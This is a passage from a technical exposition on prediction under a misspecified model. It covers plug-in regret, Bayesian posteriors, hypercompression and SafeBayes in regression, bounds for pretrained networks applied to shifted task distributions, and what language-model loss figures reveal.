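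The process in the proof is a hidden Markov chain, whose outputs depend on an underlying state that the learner doesn't see. It needs infinitely many states, one for every position in the sequence. Ryabko and Ryabko note that for hidden Markov chains with finitely many states, one predictor does succeed on every source that some such chain predicts well.

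## Estimation and Bayesian regression with a wrong noise model

Many forecasters predict with the single member of the family that best fits the past data, rather than with a mixture. This is plug-in prediction, which treats the estimated parameters as if they were the true ones. If the family assumes the wrong amount of noise, the plug-in predictor's regret against the best member can be several times that of a mixture. But in Bayesian linear regression, a mixture can have excellent log loss and still make poor point predictions.

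### Plug-in prediction

Jorma Rissanen and Philip Dawid introduced plug-in prediction independently in 1984, Rissanen for data compression and Dawid for probability forecasting. A typical use is to predict counts, such as a switchboard's hourly calls, with a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The mean is estimated by averaging the past counts, usually with one made-up count added so that the first forecast is defined.

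Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, calculated the regret for independent draws from almost any source. Their theorem covers most common families with one parameter, including the Poisson, the geometric and the normal with known variance. The regret is

(c/2) ln n + a bounded amount, where c = (variance of the source) / (variance of the best member).

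For normal distributions with variance 1, c is the variance of the source, as in the previous section. The same argument works for other families, except that a small error e in the estimated mean adds about e²/(2v) nats to the expected loss, where v is the variance of the best member. After t outcomes, the expected regret in the next round is therefore about c/(2t).

If the counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, the best Poisson distribution has a variance of only 4, so c is 4. At n = 1,000, the leading term of the plug-in predictor's regret is then 13.8 nats, compared with 3.5 for a mixture. A wrong noise model can also help the plug-in predictor. In an example from Grünwald and de Rooij, every count is 4, so c is zero and the regret stays bounded. For coins, c is always 1 because the family contains every possible coin distribution.

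An extra ten nats is little compared with the loss built into the family. Geometric counts with a mean of 4 have a variance of 20, and the best Poisson distribution loses about 0.97 nats on each of them, or 970 over 1,000 rounds. The regret matters more when someone compares log losses on a short record to choose between two families. Suppose the counts have a mean of 4 and are either Poisson or geometric. The leading terms of the plug-in regret at n = 1,000 are:

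| Source | Poisson plug-in | Geometric plug-in | Mixture over either family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Geometric | 17.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The comparison is biased towards the geometric family whichever source is true. This bias can change the choice with ten counts, but it is too small to do so with 1,000, because the wrong family then has a built-in loss of at least 415 nats. In Grünwald and de Rooij's experiments with these two families, the error rate fell more slowly with plug-in predictors than with other methods.

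### Predicting slightly outside the family

A better estimator does not solve the problem. In *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010) considered every rule that in each round forecasts with a single member of a one-parameter family. For all the common families except the Bernoulli family, they found sources with c above 1 on which the regret of any such rule grows at least as fast as (c/2) ln n, for almost every value of the mean.

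The forecast therefore has to leave the family, as the flat-prior mixture over normal distributions does with its slightly larger variance. Grünwald and Kotłowski make a similar adjustment in other families. They multiply the plug-in probability of each outcome x by

[ 1 + (x − m)²/(2tv) ] / [ 1 + 1/(2t) ],

where m is now the estimated mean and v the variance of the member with that mean. The denominator keeps the total probability at 1. For a Poisson forecast with a mean of 4 after 100 counts, the adjustment lowers the probability of a 4 by 0.5% and raises that of a 12 by about 7.5%.

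Averaged over the source, the numerator lowers the log loss by about c/(2t), which cancels the regret of the plug-in forecast. The denominator raises it by about 1/(2t). Summing over the rounds leaves a regret of about ½ ln n, whatever the variance of the source. When every count is 4, the adjustment makes the forecasts worse, because the plug-in regret was already bounded. The adjusted forecast is about as easy to compute as the plug-in forecast, and easier than many mixtures. The proof covers families with one parameter.

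### Where the posterior concentrates

The learner's posterior is the set of weights that Bayes' rule gives the family's members after some data. In 1966, R. H. Berk studied what happens to the posterior when the source lies outside the family. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) summarises this and later work as showing that the posterior concentrates on the KL projection. The theorems require stronger conditions on the family and the prior than those for a source inside the family.

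Misspecification can slow the posterior's concentration on the KL projection. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses a family of two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, as a warm-up example. Suppose the source is a coin with heads probability 0.6 and the learner starts with equal weights on the two coins in the family. The 0.8 coin is the KL projection, but after 50 tosses the posterior still has a 6% chance of favouring the 0.2 coin. If the source were the 0.8 coin, the chance would be about one in two million.

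If the source is a fair coin, the two members are equally wrong and the posterior never converges. Yet it usually puts nearly all its weight on one of them. After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which makes the odds 4³² to 1, or about 10¹⁹ to 1, in favour of one member.

A large family contains many poor members that could fit the data by luck. Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that in an artificial classification problem with an infinite family, the posterior can keep its weight on bad members forever, although those members keep changing. Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same behaviour in linear regression, one of the most widely used models in statistics.

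### A regression with easy points

Linear regression predicts a number Y from inputs X₁, X₂, … as a weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise. The standard model assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, it does not. A fair coin decides the type of each data point. On tails, the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and

Y = 0.1 (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise with variance 1/20.

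When the coin lands heads, all the inputs and Y are exactly zero. So about half the data are "easy" points with no noise that lie exactly on the true regression function.

The learner mixes over 51 linear models, which use the first 0, 1, 2, …, 50 inputs, with standard priors on the coefficients and the noise variance. The family contains a very good member, with the right four coefficients and a variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. Its predictions of Y have the smallest possible squared error, and it is right about how large that error is on average. It also has the best expected log loss in the family. For a member with noise variance σ² and expected squared error s, the expected log loss is

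s/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

A smaller s always lowers this, and for a given s the best σ² is s itself. A learner who finds the member with the best log loss has therefore also found the one with the best point predictions. (The divergence from the source to every member is infinite, because no normal distribution gives positive probability to an exact zero, but the members' expected log losses can still be compared.)

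The Bayesian learner took a long time to find the best member. Over the first 100 data points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best member. The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, and the learner underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 available inputs than with 50. In a control experiment where the noise had variance 1/40 at every point, the same learner did very well, and adding 50 useless inputs made practically no difference.

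The averages come from 30 simulated runs, and Grünwald and van Ommen stress that they have not proved anything about unlimited data. Existing theorems imply that the learner eventually recovers if there are finitely many inputs. Those theorems do not cover infinitely many inputs, for which the experiments suggest that the learner would never recover.

Several variations had the same problem. Bayesian ridge regression, which uses a single model with all 50 inputs, predicted badly. Cross-validation and the standard criteria AIC and BIC had severe problems when Grünwald and van Ommen used them to choose the number of inputs. One common prior worked well but failed when the share of easy points was larger. Giving the easy points a little scatter reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

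### Good log loss from poor members

A version of the ln(1/w) bound for continuous parameters applies here. The best member has six parameters: four slopes, an intercept and a variance. The learner's total log loss can therefore exceed the best member's by only about 3 ln n nats, or 14 nats after 100 points. Since low log loss tends to mean small squared error, this bound seems to rule out the poor predictions.

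However, low log loss goes with small squared error only for single members, and a mixture can behave unlike any of its members. The two coins are again the simplest example. If the source is a fair coin, each member's expected log loss is 0.223 nats per toss higher than that of a forecaster who knows the coin is fair, but their equal mixture forecasts exactly 1/2 and so has the same loss as that forecaster.

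In the regression, every member of the mixture has a constant variance, but the mixture has a low variance at the easy points and a higher one elsewhere because the coefficients are uncertain. The variance of its forecast is roughly σ² plus a contribution from the uncertain coefficients, each multiplied by its input. At the easy points, all the inputs are zero and that contribution almost disappears. Members with a small σ² and many uncertain coefficients can therefore combine into a forecast that is sharp there, even if each member is poor.

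A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the log loss can improve while the point predictions get worse. Suppose that at the easy points the mixture's mean is correct and its variance is a quarter of the best member's 1/40. Elsewhere its variance equals the best member's, but the squared error of its mean is 0.02. Compared with the best member's, the mixture's log loss is ½ ln 4, or 0.69 nats, lower at an easy point and 0.02 × 20, or 0.40 nats, higher at any other. On average, its log loss is 0.15 nats a point lower, but its squared error is 40% higher, at 0.035 instead of 0.025.

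Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture's log loss is far lower than the best member's. If the data came from a member P_θ, the ratio Q/P_θ would average at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the mixture beats that member by K nats or more would be at most e^(−K). In the run they plot, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best member after about 90 points. If the model were correct, the probability of this would be below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion.

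This can't happen if the family contains all mixtures of its members' one-step forecasts. Coins with heads probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 form such a family, since mixing two of them gives another coin in that range. Normal distributions do not, because a mixture of two of them can have two peaks.

The result is also consistent with Merhav and Feder's argument that good log loss leads to good decisions. Their bound requires the predictor to have a small divergence from the source itself, whereas the mixture here only has small or negative regret against a family that does not contain the source. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes even in this experiment for someone who cares only about log loss, as in data compression.

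### A lower learning rate

One repair is to let the data change the weights more slowly. The learner raises each member's likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

new weight of θ ∝ prior weight of θ × P_θ(z₁, …, zₙ)^η.

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Statisticians call the posterior computed with η a generalised posterior. When a learner compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 70% of the time, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 1.4 under ordinary Bayes. With η = 0.4, it multiplies them by only 1.14.

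In the published version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) explain why a low enough rate helps. Let P* be the best member, and for a single outcome z replace each member P_θ by

P(z) × ( P_θ(z) / P*(z) )^η.

For small η, these numbers add up to at most 1 for every θ, so they form a new family of distributions if we assign any missing probability to an outcome that never occurs. At the best member's θ, the formula gives P, so the new family contains the source. When the learner applies ordinary Bayes to this family, P and P* cancel, leaving the weights of the generalised posterior. The learner therefore gets the usual Bayesian guarantees for a source inside the family without having to know P.

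For the coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and a source of 0.6, the condition is

0.6 × 4^(−η) + 0.4 × 4^η ≤ 1,

which holds for η up to 0.29. If the source is the 0.8 coin, it holds up to 1. A lower rate has a price: the posterior needs about 1/η times as much data to concentrate.

The highest safe rate depends on the unknown source, so the learner has to find it from the data. Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, scores each candidate rate by the average log loss of the individual members, weighted by the posterior before each outcome. Scoring rates by the mixture's log loss doesn't work, because hypercompression makes rates near 1 look good. With equal weights on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the mixture loses 0.69 nats a toss, but its two members lose 0.92 on average. The expected average can never be lower than the best member's expected loss, so a rate's score doesn't improve when poor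 members happen to combine well.

In the experiments, SafeBayes tried 25 rates between 1 and 1/256. With 100 data points, it usually chose a rate near 0.4. It needed about twice as many points as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes at averaging over models, and better in ridge regression with the priors used. A simpler method, choosing the rate by cross-validation, also worked with squared error but failed badly with log loss.

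SafeBayes can only help the learner find a good member of the model, and the member with the best log loss isn't always good for the task at hand. When the task is scored by absolute loss, for example, Grünwald and van Ommen suggest building the likelihood from that loss, which solves the problem in some cases but not all.

A lower rate can also correct overconfidence about parameters, a use that Jewson reviews. Suppose the family consists of normal distributions with variance 1 and the source has variance 4. With a flat prior, the learner's 95% interval for the mean is the observed average plus or minus 1.96/√n, but it contains the true mean only 67% of the time. A rate of 1/4 doubles the width of the interval and raises its coverage to 95%. With several parameters, a single rate can't in general correct all the intervals.

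### Weights chosen for the forecast

In the last example, the lower rate corrects the interval, but the forecast still approaches a normal distribution with variance 1, so the built-in loss of 0.81 nats a round remains. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing as much of this loss as possible by choosing the weights based on the combined forecast they produce.

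One can describe ordinary Bayes as a choice of weights w that minimises the sum of two terms:

(average under w of each member's total log loss) + D(w‖prior).

The predictively oriented posterior replaces the first term by the total log loss of the averaged forecast:

−Σ_t ln( average under w of P_θ(z_t) ) + D(w‖prior).

The prior matters less as data accumulate. The first rule then usually puts all the weight on the single best member, while the second approaches the best mixture. Other scores can replace log loss, and a learning rate can set how much the prior matters.

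In their first example, McLatchie and colleagues use normal distributions with variance 1 and an unknown mean. They compare the usual posterior with their own on one source in this family and three outside it, using a score based on a distance between distributions. The two posteriors behave alike when the source is in the family. When it isn't, the usual posterior still concentrates on one mean, while theirs stays spread out and gives sensible forecasts.

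Under log loss, if the source has variance 4, weighting the means by a normal distribution with variance 3 removes the built-in loss, because adding the members' own variance of 1 reproduces the source exactly. If the source has variance 1/4, the members' forecasts are already too wide, and spreading the weights would widen the combined forecast further. The best choice is then a single mean, with a built-in loss of 0.32 nats a round.

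McLatchie and colleagues prove that their forecasts have a strictly smaller expected divergence from the source, measured by the chosen score, when there are enough data and some mixture beats every single member of the family. If the source belongs to the family, their forecasts are worse by at most roughly a constant times (ln n)/√n, under their regularity conditions. However, the weights have no simple updating rule, so each new observation requires a new optimisation.

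With log loss as the score, the method would favour mixtures like the one that predicted Y so poorly in the regression experiment, whereas SafeBayes is designed to ignore the gain in log loss that comes from mixing. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting the whole distribution than to finding one good regression function, which is what SafeBayes is suited to. The spread of the method's weights also reflects more than uncertainty about the mean. In the variance-4 example, the weights still have a variance of 3 after unlimited data, although the mean of the source is by then known exactly.

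### Checking and enlarging the model

One objection to both repairs is that they keep a model the data have already contradicted. Statisticians such as George Box and Andrew Gelman treat model checking as an essential part of Bayesian practice, and hold that the analyst should look for a better model when predictions and data disagree badly. Finding one would be easy in the regression experiment, because a plot of the data shows that half the points coincide, and ordinary Bayes does very well without them.

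Enlarging the family can also add little to the log loss. If the learner gave a weight of 0.1 to models with a separate variance for the easy points, its log loss would be at most 2.3 nats higher than that of those models. But someone has to think of the right models to add. Adding every mixture of the normal distributions is a general remedy that would rule out hypercompression, but Grünwald and van Ommen consider it impractical.

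Grünwald and van Ommen agree that checking the model is crucial and that one would probably choose another model for their data. But they argue that people often use models they know to be wrong because the models are good enough for a particular task, such as filtering spam. The misspecification may also be harder to spot in real data. They cite work by Rianne de Heide that found several real data sets on which SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary Bayes. They also regard SafeBayes as a model check itself, since a chosen learning rate far below 1 is a sign that the posterior has not concentrated as it should if the model were correct.

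Jewson concludes that a better model would remove many of these problems, but that it shouldn't sacrifice useful structure and interpretability or require too much computation. He adds that even some very complex models may be misspecified. The traditional safeguard is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the work with slightly different models and checks whether the conclusions change. Jewson says formal versions of this are rare for the likelihood. Because parameters may not mean the same thing in different models, he suggests comparing the models' predictions instead of their parameters.

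## Neural networks pretrained on one distribution and used on another

A mixture over a rich family is usually too hard to compute, but a neural network can learn to approximate its forecasts from examples. The training data determine the prior weights, so a task that makes up 1% of the data has a prior weight of 0.01. If people use the network on a different mix of tasks, it is a mismatched predictor.

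### How training produces a mixture

Suppose a program picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and tosses it many times. A network forecasts each toss from the ones before it. The program repeats this with millions of coins, adjusting the network's parameters to lower its log loss.

The network receives no information about a coin except its tosses, so its training sequences follow the mixture over all coins. Its expected log loss is lowest when its forecasts are the mixture's conditional probabilities, which Laplace's rule gives for these coins. Fan (2026) states the same result for tasks in general in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

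The parameters stay fixed after training, but the forecasts still adapt to each new coin because the past tosses are part of the input. Researchers call this in-context learning. Laplace's rule adapts in the same way, although its formula never changes. A language model also does this when it continues the pattern of a few solved examples in the prompt.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Let π(θ) be the share of task θ in training and μ(θ) its share in use. Assume for now that the network has learned the mixture exactly. Its Q is then the mixture with weights π, while the source P is the mixture with weights μ. If no task is more than r times as common in use as it was in training, then for every sequence

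P = Σ_θ μ(θ) P_θ ≤ r Σ_θ π(θ) P_θ = rQ.

Hence ln(P/Q) ≤ ln r in every run, and D(P‖Q) ≤ ln r. Over a sequence of any length, the network's total log loss is at most ln r nats higher than that of a predictor built for the new mix. For r = 100, this is 4.6 nats.

The average extra loss is also at most D(μ‖π), the divergence between the two task distributions. This follows from applying the chain rule to the joint distribution of the task and its sequence. If a kind of task made up 1% of the training data and makes up half of the new data, ln r is 3.9 nats, but the average extra loss is at most 1.6 nats.

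The extra loss comes early in the sequence. If 99% of the training coins were fair and 1% had a 0.7 chance of heads, the odds against the 0.7 coin start at 99 to 1. Each toss of such a coin lowers the natural logarithm of these odds by 0.082 on average, so the odds become even after about 56 tosses. A user who supplies only ten tosses gets forecasts close to 1/2 throughout.

The limit applies to each sequence separately. Because the parameters stay fixed, the network starts every new sequence with the same prior, however many 0.7 coins it has already seen, so the extra loss over 1,000 sequences can reach 4,600 nats. When people act on the forecasts, the bound on their average regret is weakest for short sequences. For losses between 0 and 1 and a divergence of 4.6 nats, the square-root bound is 0.68 for 20 rounds and 0.10 for 1,000.

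If a new task was impossible in training, no finite r exists. Suppose the training coins had chances of heads spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the new coin lands heads 70% of the time. The mixture's forecasts approach 1/2, because the fair coin is the training coin closest to the new one in KL divergence. Compared with someone who knows the new coin's chance of heads, the mixture keeps losing about 0.082 nats a toss. After 1,000 tosses, the total is about 88 nats. About 82 of these come from the limited range of training coins, and the other 6 from the time the forecasts take to approach 1/2.

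### Networks trained on synthetic tables

Real networks only approximate the mixture. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) examined how closely prior-data fitted networks do so. These networks make predictions from tables such as bank or hospital records. Developers generate millions of artificial tables with random rules and train the network to predict the label of one row from other, labelled rows. The network can then make predictions for a real table without further training. Real tables do not come from the generator, so almost every use is mismatched.

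Hülskamp and colleagues compare the network with a predictor that knows the true rule behind each table. They split the network's excess log loss into five terms:

excess loss = coverage + λ (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support.

Here λ is the share of real cases that the generator could produce if its output were reweighted. The five terms form three kinds of error:

| Error | Where it comes from | How they measured it |
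|---|---|---|
| Context | A finite number of rows leaves even an exact Bayesian unsure of the rule | In a simplified test, by comparing a near-exact Bayesian with a predictor that knew the rule |
| Amortization | The network's forecasts differ from the exact Bayesian's on synthetic tables | Directly in the simplified test, and in part through disagreement between networks |
| Prior (coverage, transport and off-support) | Real tables differ from synthetic ones | Not quantified |

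Coverage is the average divergence from a real rule to the closest rule the generator can produce. The transport term is positive if the network predicts badly on the tasks that become more common, and negative if it predicts well on them. A poor match between real and synthetic tables therefore does not always increase the loss. The off-support term compares the network with the closest available rule on cases the generator cannot produce, and is negative if the network does better than that rule.

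Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian forecast for the generators in current use, because they contain hidden variables and abrupt cut-offs, and some discard tables that fail a quality check. For the simplified test, Hülskamp and colleagues kept a realistic generator for the columns but produced the labels with a small random neural network. This let them approximate the Bayesian forecast by random sampling, using 24 long runs for each table.

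The prior-data fitted network's log loss was slightly higher than that of this reference. Most of the difference came from a few rows near the boundary between the two labels. With at least 1,024 labelled rows, a tenth of the forecasts accounted for over 80% of the total divergence. Relative to the reference's own sampling error, the network matched the reference less closely on large tables. With 64 labelled rows, the network's divergence from the pooled reference was 1.7 times that of a single sampling run, and with 4,096 rows it was 5.5 times. When large tables were rarer in training, these ratios rose to 3.0 and 11.

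In another test, they multiplied all the input values by 1.5, 2 or 3 and kept the labelling rule the same. An exact Bayesian doesn't need a new prior after this change, because inputs without labels carry no information about the rule. But with at least 64 labelled rows, the gap between the network and the reference grew with the multiplier. So a shift in the inputs can increase a network's error even when the exact Bayesian's prior is still correct.

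When they had no exact Bayesian forecast to compare against, Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks on separate synthetic data and compared the networks' forecasts with each other. If the networks disagree, they cannot all match the exact Bayesian forecast. Their average divergence from it equals the divergence of their averaged forecast plus the log loss that averaging saves. Of these three quantities, only the saving can be measured without the exact Bayesian forecast.

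More training data did little to reduce disagreement between networks. In one series of small networks, the error due to a limited number of training tables fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. But beyond about 10,000 training tables, the share of test rows on which two networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Larger networks disagreed somewhat less. Averaging eight full-size networks improved the log score by 0.8% on 170 real data sets.

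The full-size networks also disagreed more on unfamiliar data. The median divergence between each forecast and the average forecast was 0.0011 nats on real tables within the generator's range. It was 0.0043 nats on a second collection, where most tables had too many columns, rows or classes, or came from later periods or new groups. These figures are poor estimates of the prior error, because eight exact Bayesian predictors with the same wrong prior would agree perfectly, however badly they predicted.

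### Error bounds for new tasks

Theoretical work on in-context learning also separates the network's error in imitating the Bayesian from the Bayesian's own error on a new task. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound the Bayesian's error. After T observations from a task θ*, the average divergence between the tasks that the posterior still considers and the true one is at most

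c ln(1/π(θ*)) / T + a term of order (ln T)/T,

where π is now a density and c is a constant. The quantity ln(1/π(θ*)) plays the part that ln(1/w) plays for a finite family. The divergence is a Rényi divergence of order below 1, which is related to the Hellinger distance. Unlike KL, it stays finite when a candidate task gives probability zero to some of the outcomes that can occur. If the density is zero around the true task, the error does not shrink to zero, as with the 0.7 coin.

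The bound is smaller for extreme tasks when the training distribution has heavy tails, because those tasks are then less rare. For example, suppose each task has a single coefficient, drawn from either a normal distribution or a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. For a coefficient ten standard deviations from the centre, ln(1/π) is 50.9 under the normal distribution and 9.7 under the t distribution. At two standard deviations, the normal distribution is slightly better, at 2.9 compared with 3.7 for the t distribution.

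Azizian and Hasan saw the same pattern when they trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on linear regression. When every training step used a fresh task, light tails gave lower errors for small shifts and heavy tails for large ones. With few training tasks, heavy tails lost their advantage, because a small sample contains too few extreme tasks to learn from.

The network's own error needs a different measure of shift. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, use the chi-squared divergence,

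χ²(μ, π) = E_π[ (μ/π)² ] − 1.

Let f be the network's prediction and g the exact Bayesian's, both between −R and R, and let E be the average of (f − g)² on the training tasks. On the new tasks, the average of (f − g)² equals the training average of (μ/π)(f − g)². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√( E_π[(μ/π)²] · E_π[(f − g)⁴] ) ≤ 2R √( (χ² + 1) E ).

The last step uses the fact that |f − g| is at most 2R. Adding the Bayesian's own error gives their bound on the network's excess squared error:

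4R √( (χ² + 1) E ) + 2 × (the Bayesian's average squared error on the new tasks).

The measure of shift multiplies only the network's imitation error, which more training and a larger network can reduce. If no task becomes more than r times as common, χ² + 1 is at most r, so a shift with r = 100 makes the first term at most ten times as large. Ma and colleagues prove that, for the regression problems they study, the second term shrinks at the best possible rate for each level of difficulty, even compared with methods that are given the new task distribution.

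KL divergence cannot replace chi-squared here because it gives too little protection against failures on tasks that were rare in training. Suppose a network fails on one in a million of its training tasks. D(μ‖π) = 4.6 nats and χ² = 99 both correspond to r = 100, but the first allows these tasks to make up as much as 38% of the new tasks, and the second at most 1%. An exact Bayesian doesn't need this protection because the ln(1/w) bound also covers rare tasks, but no such bound limits a network's errors on tasks it has hardly ever seen.

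Both KL and chi-squared are infinite if the new data lie where the training data never did. The Wasserstein distance can still be small, because it measures how far, on average, probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the new ones between 1.1 and 2.1, it is only 1.1. For inputs that shift while the tasks stay the same, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) show in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* that the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the Bayesian predictions changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions.

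The bound requires that nearby inputs lead to similar predictions, for both the network and the Bayesian predictor. Its constant depends on how smooth the two predictors are, and for a deep network it can be so large that the bound has little practical value. The bound still agrees qualitatively with the experiment with the multiplied inputs.

Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that when training covered several types of task, the Bayesian predictor's error from uncertainty about the task type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In their experiments with linear and non-linear regression, a well-trained transformer needed only a few examples to perform nearly as well as a predictor that was given the type in advance.

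### When a network does better than the exact Bayesian

The mixture trained on coins with chances of heads up to 0.5 never forecasts a chance above 1/2, but a real network with the same training might. Even a fair coin gives 700 or more heads in 1,000 tosses with a probability of less than one in 10³⁶, so no such sequence appears in training, and the training loss hardly depends on what the network would forecast after one. The network may forecast about 0.7 if it has learned something close to the observed share of heads, but it won't go above 1/2 if it has learned to stop there.

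In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues reported better-than-Bayesian performance in linear regression, according to Hülskamp and colleagues. Raventós's group trained transformers on a finite list of tasks, each with its own coefficients. When the list was short, the transformers' predictions matched those of an exact Bayesian who considers only the listed tasks. Above a certain number of tasks, they matched those of a Bayesian who considers the whole family of linear tasks.

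The difference can be large for a new task. Suppose each task has eight coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the inputs have variance 1. With 1,000 training tasks on the list, the closest one to a typical new task still has a squared prediction error of about 2, compared with 8 for always predicting zero. A Bayesian limited to the list settles on a task about that far away, no matter how many examples the prompt contains. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many training tasks. A Bayesian for the whole family learns the new task's coefficients, and its error goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

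This raises the network's expected loss on the tasks it was trained on, where the Bayesian predictor for the list has the lowest possible expected loss. In Hülskamp and colleagues' terms, the network's amortization error rises, but its off-support term becomes negative.

This is less surprising if the prior is taken to be the wider distribution from which the list was sampled, since the network ends up close to the Bayesian predictor for that distribution. Azizian and Hasan describe the change as ordinary generalisation, in which a low loss on enough training tasks also means a low loss on new tasks from the same distribution. They note that Raventós and colleagues needed thousands of tasks for prompts of 16 or 64 examples, and that later papers found very different thresholds in other settings.

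It is harder to do well on tasks outside the range of the wider distribution. Azizian and Hasan cite three 2025 papers, including one by Chase Goddard and colleagues, which found that in-context learning works only to a limited extent on such tasks. No known general bound guarantees even this much, because the result depends on which rule the network has learned.

There is also direct evidence that language models are not exact Bayesians. When data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes carries no information, a Bayesian's expected next forecast equals its current one. For example, Laplace's rule first gives heads a probability of 1/2, then moves to 2/3 after a head or 1/3 after a tail. It considers the two outcomes equally likely, so its expected next forecast is still 1/2. Hülskamp and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which Fabian Falck and colleagues found that large language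 models violate this property. The ln r bound therefore describes an ideal that such models only approximate.

### What a language model's loss shows

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. The model's average log loss is the entropy of the text plus the divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. For real text, we know only the sum of these two terms.

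In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models on the same private computer code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the measure as a basis for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model.

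All three models predicted the same code, so the divergence fell by 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to the unnamed model. The share of the avoidable loss this removed depends on the entropy. If the entropy is 0.70, the divergence fell from 0.29 to 0.06, a drop of about four fifths. If the entropy is 0.30, it fell from 0.69 to 0.46, a drop of one third. The losses are consistent with both cases and show only that the entropy is at most about 0.76.

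The same uncertainty affects forecasts of further progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Since the entropy is constant, the divergence fell at the same rates. At the faster rate, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years. The loss has to level off before then, at the entropy of the code, but the curve so far does not show what that entropy is.

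Losses on different texts are harder still to compare. Suppose a model trained on newspapers has a loss of 3.0 nats per token on new articles and 3.5 on poems. The poems may be further from its training data, or they may be less predictable. If a second model with the same tokenizer, trained on other poems, has a loss of 3.2 on the same test poems, then at least 0.3 nats per token of the first model's loss was avoidable. Without a better predictor for comparison, a high loss is not evidence of mismatch. For the same reason, developers who test their models on different private texts cannot rank the models by loss.

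Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. Kaplan also points out that it measures the model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Fan gives a formula for the ideal result of a common form of this training, which rewards good answers but penalises divergence from the original model:

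new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β),

where β sets the size of the penalty. This is the same kind of reweighting that produced the worst source in a KL ball, with reward in place of loss. It makes highly rewarded answers more probable than they are in ordinary text. The log loss on ordinary text can therefore rise even as the model gets better at its new task.
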